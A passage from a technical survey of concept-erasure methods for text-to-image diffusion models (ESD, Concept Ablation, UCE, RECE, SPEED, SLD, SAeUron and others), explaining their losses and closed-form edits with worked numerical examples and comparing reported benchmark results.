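Results labelled "ESD" can also come from quite different amounts of training. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001, Lu and colleagues used 200 at 0.00002, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) used 200 at 0.0001. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a crude limit on how far a weight can move. The limits here are about 0.01, 0.004 and 0.02, respectively. An audit report should therefore give the training settings along with the method's name.

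Newer models need adapted versions of these methods. Many use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction in which the noisy picture should move) instead of the noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an adaptation that applies ESD's negative target to velocities, adds a penalty on attention to the concept's words, and trains separately to preserve unrelated concepts. Models that process text and image tokens together in a single stream are harder to adapt these methods to, because they have no separate cross-attention layers to train. *Z-Erase* (2026) adds a framework that separates the two kinds of token. ESD-x and other fine-tuning methods worked on a single-stream model with this framework, but image generation collapsed without it.

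### Concept Ablation

ESD moves the model away from the target concept but doesn't specify what it should generate instead. Concept Ablation, which Kumari and colleagues introduced in 2023, specifies this with an anchor, a second prompt whose images should replace those of the target. For example, to erase Grumpy Cat, a famous internet cat, the anchor could be "cat".

The aim is that the prompt "Grumpy Cat" should produce the same distribution of images as "cat". The method measures the gap between the distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two are identical. In a diffusion model this turns into something easy to compute. Each sampling step draws from a Gaussian whose spread is fixed and whose centre depends on the predicted noise, so the divergence between two such steps is proportional to the squared difference between the two predictions. The loss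 is

$$L_{\text{CA}} = \mathbb{E}_{z_t,t}\left[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c,t) - \text{sg}\left(\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,a,t)\right)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $a$ is the anchor prompt, $z_t$ is a noisy image of the anchor and $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) tells the training algorithm to treat the anchor's prediction as a constant, so that "Grumpy Cat" moves towards "cat" and not the other way round. If "Grumpy Cat" gives 0.5 and "cat" gives 0.35, the target is 0.35.

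Both predictions come from the network in training, so the anchor can drift as the weights change. A second term, the prior loss, counters this by continuing standard training on anchor images with their correct captions. A variant of the method replaces the comparison of predictions with standard training on pictures of ordinary cats captioned "Grumpy Cat".

The training data are images of the anchor, which the original model can generate, so nobody has to collect or make pictures of the target, which helps when such pictures are unlawful. Engineers often train only the cross-attention weights. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* does so with 100 updates per concept.

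Besides the risk that the anchor includes the target, the typical failure is leakage to neighbouring concepts. *All but One* reports this effect, so erasing one famous cat could make other named cats look generic too. The prior loss protects the anchor but does little for a neighbour that has its own name. A 2026 extension by Lee and colleagues adds 200 auxiliary prompts and gradient projection, a technique that removes the part of each update that would disturb chosen directions. It needs far more training, with 2,000 updates for most requests.

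### Training against the concept's own images

Gradient ascent is the bluntest method. Ordinary training lowers the error with which the network predicts the noise in a captioned picture. Gradient ascent takes pictures of the target and raises that error, which amounts to lowering the negated loss:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z_t,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

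A squared error has no upper limit, so this loss has no minimum and training never converges. If the correct noise is 0.4, predicting 10.4 gives a lower loss than predicting 1.4, and predicting 100.4 gives a lower loss still. If training continues too long, it ruins the whole network, because the same weights also generate everything else, so the engineer's main decision is when to stop.

Lu and colleagues generated 500 images of each target with the original model, then trained on these images and their prompts with the loss negated, which makes the concept less likely. (Their main text describes this effect correctly, but one passage in their appendix reverses it.) They stopped after 60 updates for most concepts and after only 10 for the English springer spaniel and the garbage truck. Even with these early stops, a classifier recognised only 52% of the edited models' images of unrelated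 concepts, compared with about 70% for ESD.

Task-vector subtraction avoids the endless loss by training in the opposite direction first. The engineer fine-tunes the network on pictures of the target until it draws the target more readily, records how every weight changed, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original weights:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta)$$

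Here $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights after fine-tuning and $\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta$ is the task vector. If fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.40 to 0.42, then at $\alpha = 1.75$ the edited weight is $0.40 - 1.75 \times 0.02 = 0.365$. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues proposed this kind of arithmetic for models in general, and in 2024 Pham and colleagues applied it to concept erasure.

Lu and colleagues used 500 images and 200 updates for the first stage, changed the weights of the U-Net, and set $\alpha$ to 1.75. Subtraction assumes that if moving the weights in one direction strengthens a concept, moving them in the opposite direction will weaken it and do little else. This assumption may not hold. Training never evaluates the network with its final weights, so the engineer has to try several values of $\alpha$ and inspect the results. The usual failure is again harm to other concepts,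 though in the same comparison subtraction did less harm than gradient ascent, and 60% of unrelated images were recognised after subtraction.

Both methods need pictures of the target, and task vectors also need a temporary model that generates it better than the original does. If the target is prohibited content, these requirements could create a legal problem. A model adapted to produce such material comes close to what section 72 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act describes, even if its makers soon delete it.

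### SalUn

The methods so far choose weights by the type of layer or change a whole network. SalUn (short for saliency unlearning), which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2023, chooses them one at a time, according to how strongly each affects the model's loss on the target. First, the method takes images of the concept and computes the gradient of a forgetting loss $L_f$ with respect to every weight. It then builds a mask:

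$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \left|\partial L_f / \partial \theta_i\right| \ge \gamma\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training may change weight $i$ only if $m_i = 1$. The threshold $\gamma$ is often the median gradient size, which lets half of the weights change. If four weights have gradients of 0.9, −0.7, 0.1 and 0.02, the median size is 0.4, so only the first two may change.

The second stage resembles Concept Ablation, but it works on images of the target. Given a noisy picture of a cat, the model learns to match its prediction for "cat" to the prediction for a different prompt, such as "dog". Another loss term continues ordinary training on a set of retained images, so the method needs pictures of both the target and other things.

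The mask's weakness is that a weight with a large gradient for cats may also matter for other concepts. A weight that helps to draw fur will probably pass the threshold, and changing it can harm foxes as well. The retained images protect foxes only if some of them show foxes or something similar. The mask can also miss weights that matter for cats, since a weight just below the threshold stays unchanged and keeps contributing whatever it did to drawing a cat.

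### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has also narrowed the training by restricting it to certain noise levels. A diffusion model tends to determine the layout of a picture early, at high noise, and the fine detail later. Training at every noise level may therefore disturb steps that have little to do with the target concept.

In *SDErasure* (ICLR 2026), Miao, Fang and colleagues argue that each concept depends on a small set of critical denoising steps. They find these steps with a diffusion classifier, which uses the denoising network to recognise images. Such a classifier generally adds noise to a picture, has the network predict the noise under several prompts, and picks the prompt with the smallest error. Comparing the errors at each noise level can show where the target's name makes a real difference to the prediction.

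Training then changes the network's predictions at the key steps. The loss can align them with an anchor's predictions, which replaces the concept, or work without an anchor, which erases it. Two further losses protect quality, one for the early steps and one for other concepts.

Miao and colleagues report that the method eliminates the target concept and improves the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 9.51 to 6.74. FID compares the overall statistics of two collections of images, and a lower value means that they are more alike. The improvement is evidence about image quality, but only weak evidence of how thoroughly the concept was erased. Because the method trains on only some steps, the concept may also survive at the others. All steps share the same weights, so a change at one noise level affects the rest, but not necessarily enough to erase the concept there. A different sampler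 may use noise levels that the training skipped, so the auditor should vary the number and spacing of steps.

*Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) had already proposed a similar method, KSCU, which fine-tunes only at key steps and also varies the prompts' wording.

TICoE, the 2026 method of Li and colleagues that mixes several phrases for a concept, keeps ESD's negative target but applies it to different training images. ESD uses partly denoised images generated by the trainable copy. As erasure progresses, these images presumably stop showing the concept, such as a church, so training then rarely covers cases where a church is already forming. TICoE instead adds noise to reference images of churches, which keeps churches in the training data throughout.

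The method also processes each noisy latent at full, three-quarters and half size. For a 64 by 64 grid, this gives $4{,}096 + 2{,}304 + 1{,}024 = 7{,}424$ positions. A small transformer, trained together with the U-Net, exchanges information between these positions. The method keeps the output at the 4,096 full-size positions, scales it and adds it to the original latent. This is meant to help training distinguish a church from things that share only its outline or surroundings.

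Li and colleagues report that TICoE erased concepts more precisely than earlier methods based on text alone or on text and images, and did less damage to similar-looking content. Part of the evidence comes from their own score for similar-looking content, so independent tests would make the result more convincing. Other recent methods, such as STEREO, also train against inputs chosen to bring the concept back.

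### What the losses reward

ESD's derivation begins with a distribution in which pictures of the concept are rare, but its loss constrains only the prediction made with the prompt $c$. The empty-prompt prediction in the formula comes from the frozen copy, and the loss does not depend on what the edited copy predicts without a prompt. This also holds for ESD-u, which trains layers that act whatever the prompt is. Its effects spread for that reason, but the loss still reaches its minimum once the prediction for $c$ matches its target.

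Concept Ablation and SalUn likewise train the network to respond to one prompt as if it were another. Gradient ascent and the first stage of a task vector use captioned pictures, so their losses also measure the network's prediction when it is given the prompt. These last two methods often damage the concept itself more, because they make large changes throughout the network, but their losses don't measure that damage.

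Lu and colleagues use the term "destruction" for erasure that lowers a concept's unconditional likelihood, meaning how readily the network produces the concept with no prompt. They conclude that most existing techniques instead rely on avoidance, which steers the network away from the concept. This is unsurprising, because these losses don't reward removal directly. A loss that did would have to include something like the edited network's error on noisy pictures of cats with an empty prompt. If that error is as low as the original model's, the network can still turn a half-finished picture of a cat into a finished one, however it responds to the word "cat".

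## Erasing a concept by editing weights without full retraining

Fine-tuning takes many small updates because nobody can solve directly for the best weights of a whole denoising network. The key and value matrices in cross-attention are an exception because each only multiplies a token's vector. Once an engineer has decided what output each vector should give, a formula supplies the matrix that comes closest. This is called a closed-form solution, and it needs no training or images. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, timed several methods on the same type of graphics card. ESD took 3,720 seconds, Concept Ablation took 1,400, and Unified Concept Editing, the closed-form method that many later ones build on, took 1.2.

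### Unified Concept Editing

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) comes from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. The engineer writes two lists, a set $E$ of concepts to erase and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve, and the text encoder turns each entry into an embedding $c$. For each key or value matrix, with original weights $W_{\text{old}}$, UCE looks for the new matrix $W$ that minimises

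$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum maps each erased embedding to a chosen output $v_i^*$, and the second keeps the output of each retained embedding unchanged. Usually $v_i^*$ is the original output for a replacement, such as "art" in place of an artist's name or the empty prompt in place of nudity. If a name has several tokens, UCE matches its last token to the last token of the replacement.

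A sum of squares like this has its minimum where the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_{i\in E}(Wc_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P}(Wc_j - W_{\text{old}}c_j)\,c_j^\top = 0$$

Moving every term with $W$ to one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the solution:

$$W = \left(\sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P}W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^\top\right)\left(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top\right)^{-1}$$

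The inverse exists only if the embeddings on the two lists together span the embedding space. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 that space has 768 dimensions, so a short list isn't enough. UCE adds 768 artificial entries to the retained list, each with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. If the retained list contains only those entries, the formula reduces to that of TIME, an older method that penalizes all changes to the matrix equally. UCE also lets users name the concepts that are most important to preserve.

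#### A worked example

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the matrix is a single row, $W_{\text{old}} = (2, 1)$. The embedding for "cat" is $(1, 0)$, so its output is 2, which the engineer wants to change to 0. The engineer also wants to keep "sofa", which has embedding $(0, 1)$ and output 1. In the formula, the first bracket is $0\cdot(1,0) + 1\cdot(0,1) = (0,1)$ and the second is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so the new weights are $(0, 1)$. The output for "cat" is now 0, and the output for "sofa" is still 1.

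The edit can also change the output for words on neither list. The word "fox", with the embedding $(0.8, 0.6)$, had an output of $0.8 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 = 2.2$ with the old weights, but only 0.6 with the new ones. The output falls because the embedding for "fox" points largely in the same direction as the one for "cat".

Adding "fox" to the retained list helps only partly, because two weights must now satisfy three conditions. The formula gives $(0.64, 1.48)$. The fox's output recovers to 1.40, still well short of 2.2, while the cat's rises to 0.64 and the sofa's drifts from 1 to 1.48. The edit now meets none of the three conditions exactly. A real matrix has 768 weights in each row, so it can satisfy many more conditions at once, but each added concept uses up some of that capacity.

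#### How well it works

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on the ten object classes they had used for ESD, without naming any concepts to retain. A classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images on average, against 12.6% for ESD-u. Recognition of the other nine classes was 79.8%, slightly above the original model's level, whereas ESD-u had lowered it by 15 points. The classifier recognised churches in 8.4% of images after UCE had erased them, compared with most images after ESD-u. Garbage trucks were erased least well, at 14.8%. This is a fairly easy test of retention because the classes, which include French horns and golf balls, have little in common.

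Artists' styles overlap more, and the retained list matters for them. When the team erased ten artists, they had to retain at least 500 others to keep artists on neither list almost unchanged. With a pool of 1,000 artists, UCE could erase 100 and retain the other 900 with little loss of general image quality, but the model had broken down by 500 erasures.

### RECE

UCE changes the output for the embedding of "cat", but some other embedding may now give the output that "cat" used to give. In the example, the edited weights are $(0, 1)$, and the embedding $(0, 2)$ produces a 2, just as "cat" did before. Gong and colleagues' method, Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure (RECE), looks for such embeddings and erases them too:

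1. Erase the concept with UCE.
2. Find the embedding $c'$ that comes closest, in the edited model, to what the concept's embedding $c$ did in the original one.
3. Put $c'$ on the list of concepts to erase and apply UCE again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

Step 2 is another least-squares problem with a closed-form solution:

$$\min_{c'}\ \sum_k\lVert W_k^{\text{new}}c' - W_k^{\text{old}}c\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2$$

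The sum covers every key and value matrix in the network. The last term keeps $c'$ short, which limits the damage from erasing it. In the two-number example, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives $c' = (0, 1.82)$, and erasing that embedding lowers the sofa's output from 1 to 0.23. With $\lambda = 1$, $c'$ is $(0, 1)$ and the sofa's output falls only to 0.5. The example exaggerates the harm, because a matrix with one row can't give "sofa" and the new embedding unrelated outputs. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the 768 numbers in $c'$ have to match about 25,000 outputs at once, so $c'$ can usually only approximate the concept.

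Gong and colleagues chose the number of rounds by trial and error. While erasing nudity, they generated a picture from each round's embedding. The embeddings from the first three rounds still produced nudity and the next two did not, so they used three rounds. Erasing an embedding that no longer evokes the concept only harms the model. For artists' styles, they used one round.

On the 4,703 prompts also used to test ESD, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 186 after UCE, 121 after ESD-u and 66 after RECE. The whole RECE edit took 3.4 seconds. It changed ordinary images somewhat more than UCE did. The FID between the edited and original models' images of everyday captions was 2.82 for RECE and 1.82 for UCE.

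RECE starts its search from a word, so what it erases depends on what the model associates with that word. When Gong and colleagues gave the original model the prompt "nudity", 60 images contained 89 exposed female body parts and one male body part. The erasure was uneven in the same direction, reducing female nudity by 96% and male nudity by 82%. Each round also finds only the best match for each concept and may leave others in place. Testers who optimised prompts using the edited weights still brought nudity back in about 65% of attempts, compared with about 80% after UCE.

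### Many concepts at once

A company that receives removal requests from a hundred actors could put all the names into one UCE edit. But the demands on the matrices would start to conflict, as they did when "fox" was added to the list. MACE and SPEED deal with this conflict in different ways.

MACE (Mass Concept Erasure), which Shilin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines closed-form edits with training. It first edits the cross-attention weights so that the other words in a prompt stop carrying information about the target. It then trains a separate LoRA for each concept and merges the LoRAs into one set of weights. Adding them together would change shared outputs too much. For example, if the LoRAs for two similar-looking actors each lower an output by 2, their sum lowers it by 4. MACE instead solves a least-squares problem much like UCE's, in which the target output for each name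 is the one its own LoRA would give.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that MACE can erase up to 100 concepts. It also describes EMCID, which adds a training stage to closed-form updates and handles over 1,000 simultaneous edits, though these are not necessarily erasures. MACE requires training a separate LoRA for each concept, which is partly why *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) leaves it out of a comparison.

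#### SPEED

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) present *SPEED*, which avoids training. They object that UCE trades erasure against preservation, and offer a proof that it always leaves some error on the retained concepts. The proof can't be right in general, because the first edit in the worked example left the sofa's output at exactly 1. The output didn't change because the embeddings of "cat" and "sofa" are at right angles. Real embeddings overlap, so the objection usually holds in practice.

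Their remedy is to allow only changes $\Delta$ to the matrix that have no effect at all on the retained embeddings:

$$\Delta c_j = 0\quad\text{for every } j\in P$$

The changes that satisfy this condition form a null space, and SPEED uses the change in that space that best erases the concept. If only "sofa" is on the retained list, the first weight in the example can change freely, and the change $(-2, 0)$ erases the cat. If "fox" is also on the list, neither weight can change, so the cat is not erased.

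The same thing can happen in 768 dimensions, since each retained concept that isn't a mixture of the others uses up one dimension. Li and colleagues started their tests from 1,352 fictional characters or 1,734 artistic styles, more than enough to fill the space. SPEED therefore calculates how far an unprotected erasure would move the output of each retained concept and drops those that would move less than average. It then adds slight variations of the concepts that remain. Whatever the target, it also holds fixed the embeddings of the empty prompt and of the marker that begins every prompt, because both take part in every image. With these refinements, erasing Van Gogh changed pictures in four other artists' styles much less, with an average FID of 29 instead of 50.

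SPEED edits only the value matrices, on the grounds that keys mostly govern layout and values govern content. Few directions have exactly zero effect on real embeddings, so the method accepts any direction whose effect is below a small threshold.

Li and colleagues compared the methods by erasing celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and running a face recogniser on the resulting images. The recogniser identified the celebrity in about 90% of the original model's portraits.

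| Method | Time for 10 people | Time for 100 people | Erased people still recognised (10 erased) | Retained people recognised (10 erased) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 900 s | 9,000 s | 60.8% | 77.9% |
| UCE | 1.5 s | 2.1 s | 0.2% | 71.2% |
| RECE | 2.5 s | 11.0 s | 0.3% | 67.4% |
| MACE | 207 s | 1,736 s | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| SPEED | 3.8 s | 5.0 s | 1.8% | 89.1% |

With 100 people erased, the recogniser still identified 4.8% of them after MACE and 5.9% after SPEED. It identified 80.2% of the retained people after MACE and 85.5% after SPEED. UCE and RECE no longer preserved the rest of the model at that scale. MACE's results are close to SPEED's, but MACE takes 29 minutes and SPEED takes five seconds.

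These scores are weak evidence of how the edit affects an actor nobody thought to list, because the test used the same 100 retained celebrities as the edit. MACE also did much worse on cartoon characters. After it had erased Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, Pikachu's CLIP score (a measure of how well a picture matches its prompt) fell from 27.4 to 19.8, about the same as the score for the erased Snoopy. SPEED left Pikachu's score unchanged. Li and colleagues ran MACE with its default settings, and tuning it for this task might have improved its results.

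### Pruning neurons

All of these methods change how the network responds to text. ConceptPrune (Chavhan and colleagues, 2024) instead edits the feed-forward layers, which come after attention and process each position of the latent grid separately. Each neuron in such a layer computes one number from the features at a position, and the layer then combines these numbers. Like UCE, ConceptPrune needs no training. According to *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025), it runs the network, identifies the neurons that a concept activates and sets them to zero.

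Like the weights for SalUn's mask, the neurons to remove are hard to choose because a neuron that is active for cats may also help to draw foxes. Erasing each additional concept also removes more neurons, and the model is not retrained to make up for the loss.

Pruning has one advantage over a cross-attention edit because a zeroed neuron stays at zero regardless of the prompt, so pruning can also weaken cats that the model adds unprompted. But the method chooses which neurons to zero based on a limited set of runs, so it may miss neurons that help draw cats only in other circumstances.

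### How much of the network an edit changes

The cross-attention key and value matrices make up 2.23% of the denoising network's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL, a larger successor, according to *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). In version 1.5, that is about 19 million of 860 million parameters. The share is higher in SDXL because that model has 70 cross-attention layers instead of 16, and its text vectors hold 2,048 numbers instead of 768. SPEED edits only the value matrices, which are half of these parameters.

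UCE leaves all other weights in the file unchanged, so an auditor who subtracts the original weights from the edited ones will find zeros throughout the self-attention layers, feed-forward layers and residual blocks. The activations in those layers still change when a prompt names the concept, because cross-attention passes them different values, but each layer would give the same output as before for the same input.

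Deng and colleagues conclude that such edits cut the path from text to concept but leave the network able to reconstruct the concept, so their own method, AVCE, also edits self-attention. This plausibly explains the recoveries they observed, but unchanged weights alone don't prove it. The image layers might supply only a generic furry animal and depend on cross-attention for the features that make it a cat. If no text vector could produce those features through the edited matrices, changing 2% of the weights might have removed the concept.

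Some evidence suggests that the outcome of erasure depends on the concept. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) added activation patterns from the original model to UCE-edited models as they generated images. A detector then found the erased concept in every test image for bicycles and in 76% for cats, but in none for Pikachu. UCE had left the image layers untouched in all three cases. These results don't settle whether the concepts survived the edit, because the added patterns may have supplied part of what the detector found for bicycles and cats, and Pikachu might return under a different test.

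Editing a large share of the weights also doesn't prove that the concept is gone. ESD changes 94.65% of the denoising network, according to Gong and colleagues, but its loss measures only the response to a prompt.

### Newer transformer models

According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, UCE can be applied to any model with linear cross-attention projections, including SDXL and transformers such as PixArt-α. The same should hold for the variant in *Empty SPACE* (2026), which repeats the closed-form update and leaves many entries of the edited matrices at zero. Neither method will necessarily work well on every model it can be applied to.

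The formula is harder to apply to FLUX than to Stable Diffusion. In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the same vector for "cat" from the text encoder at every denoising step, so a single embedding $c_i$ can represent the concept. In FLUX, text and image positions attend to each other, and the text vectors change from layer to layer. By the tenth layer, the vector for "cat" depends on the partly denoised image, and therefore on the starting noise and the step. An engineer would have to collect many examples of this vector at each layer, or edit only the projection that the text passes through before the first layer.

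FLUX's later layers use the same key and value matrices for text and image, so editing them changes how parts of the picture influence one another as well as how the prompt influences the picture. This presumably poses a greater risk to other concepts than editing matrices that process only text.

Few results exist for models of this kind. Li and colleagues adapted SPEED to Stable Diffusion 3, which also lets text and image attend to each other, but they show only example images. Deng and colleagues tested AVCE on FLUX, but it follows its closed-form edits with fine-tuning, so those results don't isolate the effect of the edits.

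## Suppressing a concept while the model runs

An operator who runs the model on its own servers can suppress a concept without changing the weights by intervening each time someone requests a picture. The intervention can change the noise prediction, the attention layers or the activations passed between blocks of the network. It takes effect immediately, and the operator can adjust or remove it.

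### Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023, adds a term to the guidance formula. Besides the usual two runs per step, with the user's prompt $c$ and the empty prompt $\varnothing$, SLD makes a third with a text $u$ that describes the unwanted content. With $\epsilon_c$, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ and $\epsilon_u$ for the three predictions, the sampler uses

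$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,\left[(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing) - \mu\,(\epsilon_u - \epsilon_\varnothing)\right]$$

The first difference is ordinary guidance towards the prompt, and the second is the direction towards the unwanted content. SLD repeats the subtraction in every run, while ESD trains a similar one into the weights.

The weight $\mu$ has its own value for each number in the latent grid. The released code computes it as

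$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min\left(1,\ k\,|\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u|\right) & \text{if } \epsilon_c - \epsilon_u < \lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $k$ sets the strength and the threshold $\lambda$ determines how much of the grid the term affects. (A momentum term, left out here, carries part of the correction over from earlier steps.)

Suppose the target is "cat" and the user asks for "a pet on a sofa". For one number in its output, the network predicts 0.2 with the empty prompt, 0.5 with the user's prompt and 0.4 with "cat". Ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$. SLD's strongest preset, Max, has $k = 5{,}000$ and a threshold of $\lambda = 1$. The user's prompt gives a prediction 0.1 higher than "cat" does. This gap is below the threshold, so $\mu$ is 1 and the result is $0.2 + 7.5 \times (0.3 - 0.2) = 0.95$. The Medium preset has $\lambda =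 0.01$, which the gap exceeds, so $\mu$ is 0 and the result stays at 2.45. Medium also waits ten steps before it intervenes, so the layout forms as usual, while Max acts from the first step.

Max therefore suppresses more and disturbs more. Meng and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1. On prompts that tend to produce nudity, the share of images with detected nudity fell from 61.5% to 3.5%. On 5,000 everyday captions, the CLIP score fell from 31.73 to 28.91, the lowest of the ten methods they compared. For Medium on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, list 212 detected body parts, down from 743, and a CLIP score of 30.90, down from 31.34 for the original model. The two tests used different models and measures, so they give only a rough idea of how much the extra strength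 affects ordinary images.

SLD can suppress a concept even when the prompt never names it, because it conditions the network on that concept at each step. It was less effective on objects. At the Max setting, a detector still found birds in 64% of images and couches in 67%, down from about 90% for each. SLD suppressed six concepts at once in this test, while the weight-editing methods erased one at a time, which probably put SLD at a disadvantage.

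### Concept Corrector

Meng and colleagues argue that negative guidance can't remove features that have already formed in an image. Their method, Concept Corrector, checks the image partway through generation and intervenes only if it detects the concept.

After 10 of the 50 steps, and again after 30, Concept Corrector decodes the current estimate of the finished picture, $\hat{x}_0$, and asks a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) whether the target is present. If the answer is no, generation continues as usual. If it is yes, the remaining steps use a different form of cross-attention:

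$$(1 - M)\cdot\text{Attention}(z_t, c) + M\cdot\text{Attention}'(z_t, n)$$

Here $c$ is the user's prompt and $n$ is a replacement text the operator chooses. For nudity, Meng and colleagues used "Covered from neck to toe in clothing". The mask $M$ is 1 where the replacement should apply and 0 elsewhere. After the first check, the mask covers positions whose queries match the target's name more strongly than average, so a cat on a sofa could become a dog while the sofa stays the same. After the second check, it covers the whole image, because few steps remain and a style has no particular location. The prime marks a small change to the softmax that scales down the match scores. Without this change, the start-of-text marker sometimes receives most of the attention, and the replacement has little effect.

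A check can come too early or too late. With a single check before any denoising, 58% of images still showed nudity, because the estimate was too vague to recognise. With one after 10 steps, 12% did, but with one after 40 steps, 53.5% did, because too little of the run remained to repaint the figure. With both checks, only 4% of images showed nudity. Birds, couches and two painters' styles also appeared in less than 5% of images, but "shock", a loose category that includes blood and distorted faces, remained in 37%.

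Concept Corrector ran 10.9% faster than SLD, even with a large vision-language model doing the checks. On everyday captions its CLIP score was 30.81, about 0.9 below the original model's. Images that pass both checks are identical to the original model's, so the drop must come from images the method altered. Some of those images' captions probably produced a couch they didn't mention, and others may have triggered false alarms.

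### SAeUron

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) changes the activations directly. A single activation usually contributes to many unrelated things, so the method first converts the activations into a form in which a concept depends on only a few numbers.

The translation uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features chosen from a much larger set. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Cywiński and Deja record the output of one cross-attention block while the model generates images. At each step this output is a 16 by 16 grid, with a vector $x$ of 1,280 numbers at every position. The autoencoder computes

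$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right),\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, with an extra term that revives features that never become active. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. The training activations came from 81,600 prompts at 50 denoising steps each.

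The next stage finds the features that belong to the target. Let $\bar{z}_i(D)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ over a set of examples $D$. With $D_c$ for examples that contain the concept and $D_{\neg c}$ for those that don't, the score at a given denoising step is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\bar{z}_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \bar{z}_j(D_c)} - \frac{\bar{z}_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \bar{z}_j(D_{\neg c})}$$

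If a feature for cats' ears supplies 3% of all feature activation on cat pictures and 0.2% on other pictures, its score is 0.028. A fur feature that supplies 2% and 1.5% scores 0.005, because it also activates on pictures of foxes. Most features score close to zero. For dogs, the highest-scoring features responded to parts such as ears and paws. An operator can inspect these features before blocking any of them.

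During generation, the autoencoder sits between the chosen block and the next one. Wherever a selected feature exceeds its overall average, its value changes to

$$z_i' = \gamma\,\bar{z}_i(D_c)\,z_i$$

with a negative multiplier $\gamma$. If the feature averages 2 on cat pictures and currently has a value of 3, then $\gamma = -1$ turns it into $-6$, and $\gamma = -10$ into $-60$. The method thus goes well beyond switching the feature off. The decoder turns the altered features back into an activation vector, adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and passes the result on. All this adds 1.92% to the generation time, and one autoencoder can serve several targets at once.

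#### Results

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles and its own fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It did best on styles, where a classifier failed to recognise the erased style in 95.8% of images and still recognised other styles and the objects in over 99%. Objects were harder:

| Method | Erased object not recognised | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised |
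|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |

SalUn beat SAeUron on all three object measures, though SAeUron had the best average across styles and objects. Such rankings depend a good deal on the benchmark. When Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on ten quite different classes, it kept recognition of other objects at about 80%, twice its figure here.

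The first column also has a weakness, because an erasure counts as successful whenever the classifier fails to recognise the object, even if the image is just a grey smear.

### Good detectors, poor controls

Cassano and colleagues used a vision-language model to check images made with this kind of steering for visible artefacts, such as blank patches and ghostly outlines. It detected them in 57% of SAeUron's images overall and 98% for birds, compared with 2% for the same diffusion model with no erasure.

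They traced the damage to the multiplier. With a typical setting, 27.6% of the steered activation values fell outside the original range. Activation vectors, normally about 100 in length, sometimes reached 1,000. The later layers had never received such inputs in training. Smaller multipliers avoid this but often leave the object in the picture.

*SAEmnesia* (2026), an earlier method from some of the same researchers, has the same problem as SAeUron, even though it trains the autoencoder with labels so that each concept depends on a single feature. The vision-language model detected artefacts in 49.8% of SAEmnesia's images, which is probably an underestimate. On a set of 150 images that 18 people also judged, the people found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's outputs, while the model detected them in only 39.5%.

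The features were much better at showing where an object is. Cassano and colleagues therefore use them only to mark positions in the grid, and give the removal to a method called Patch Embedding Replacement (PER):

1. Mark every position where a feature of the target is more active than its average.
2. Extend the marked area by one position in each direction.
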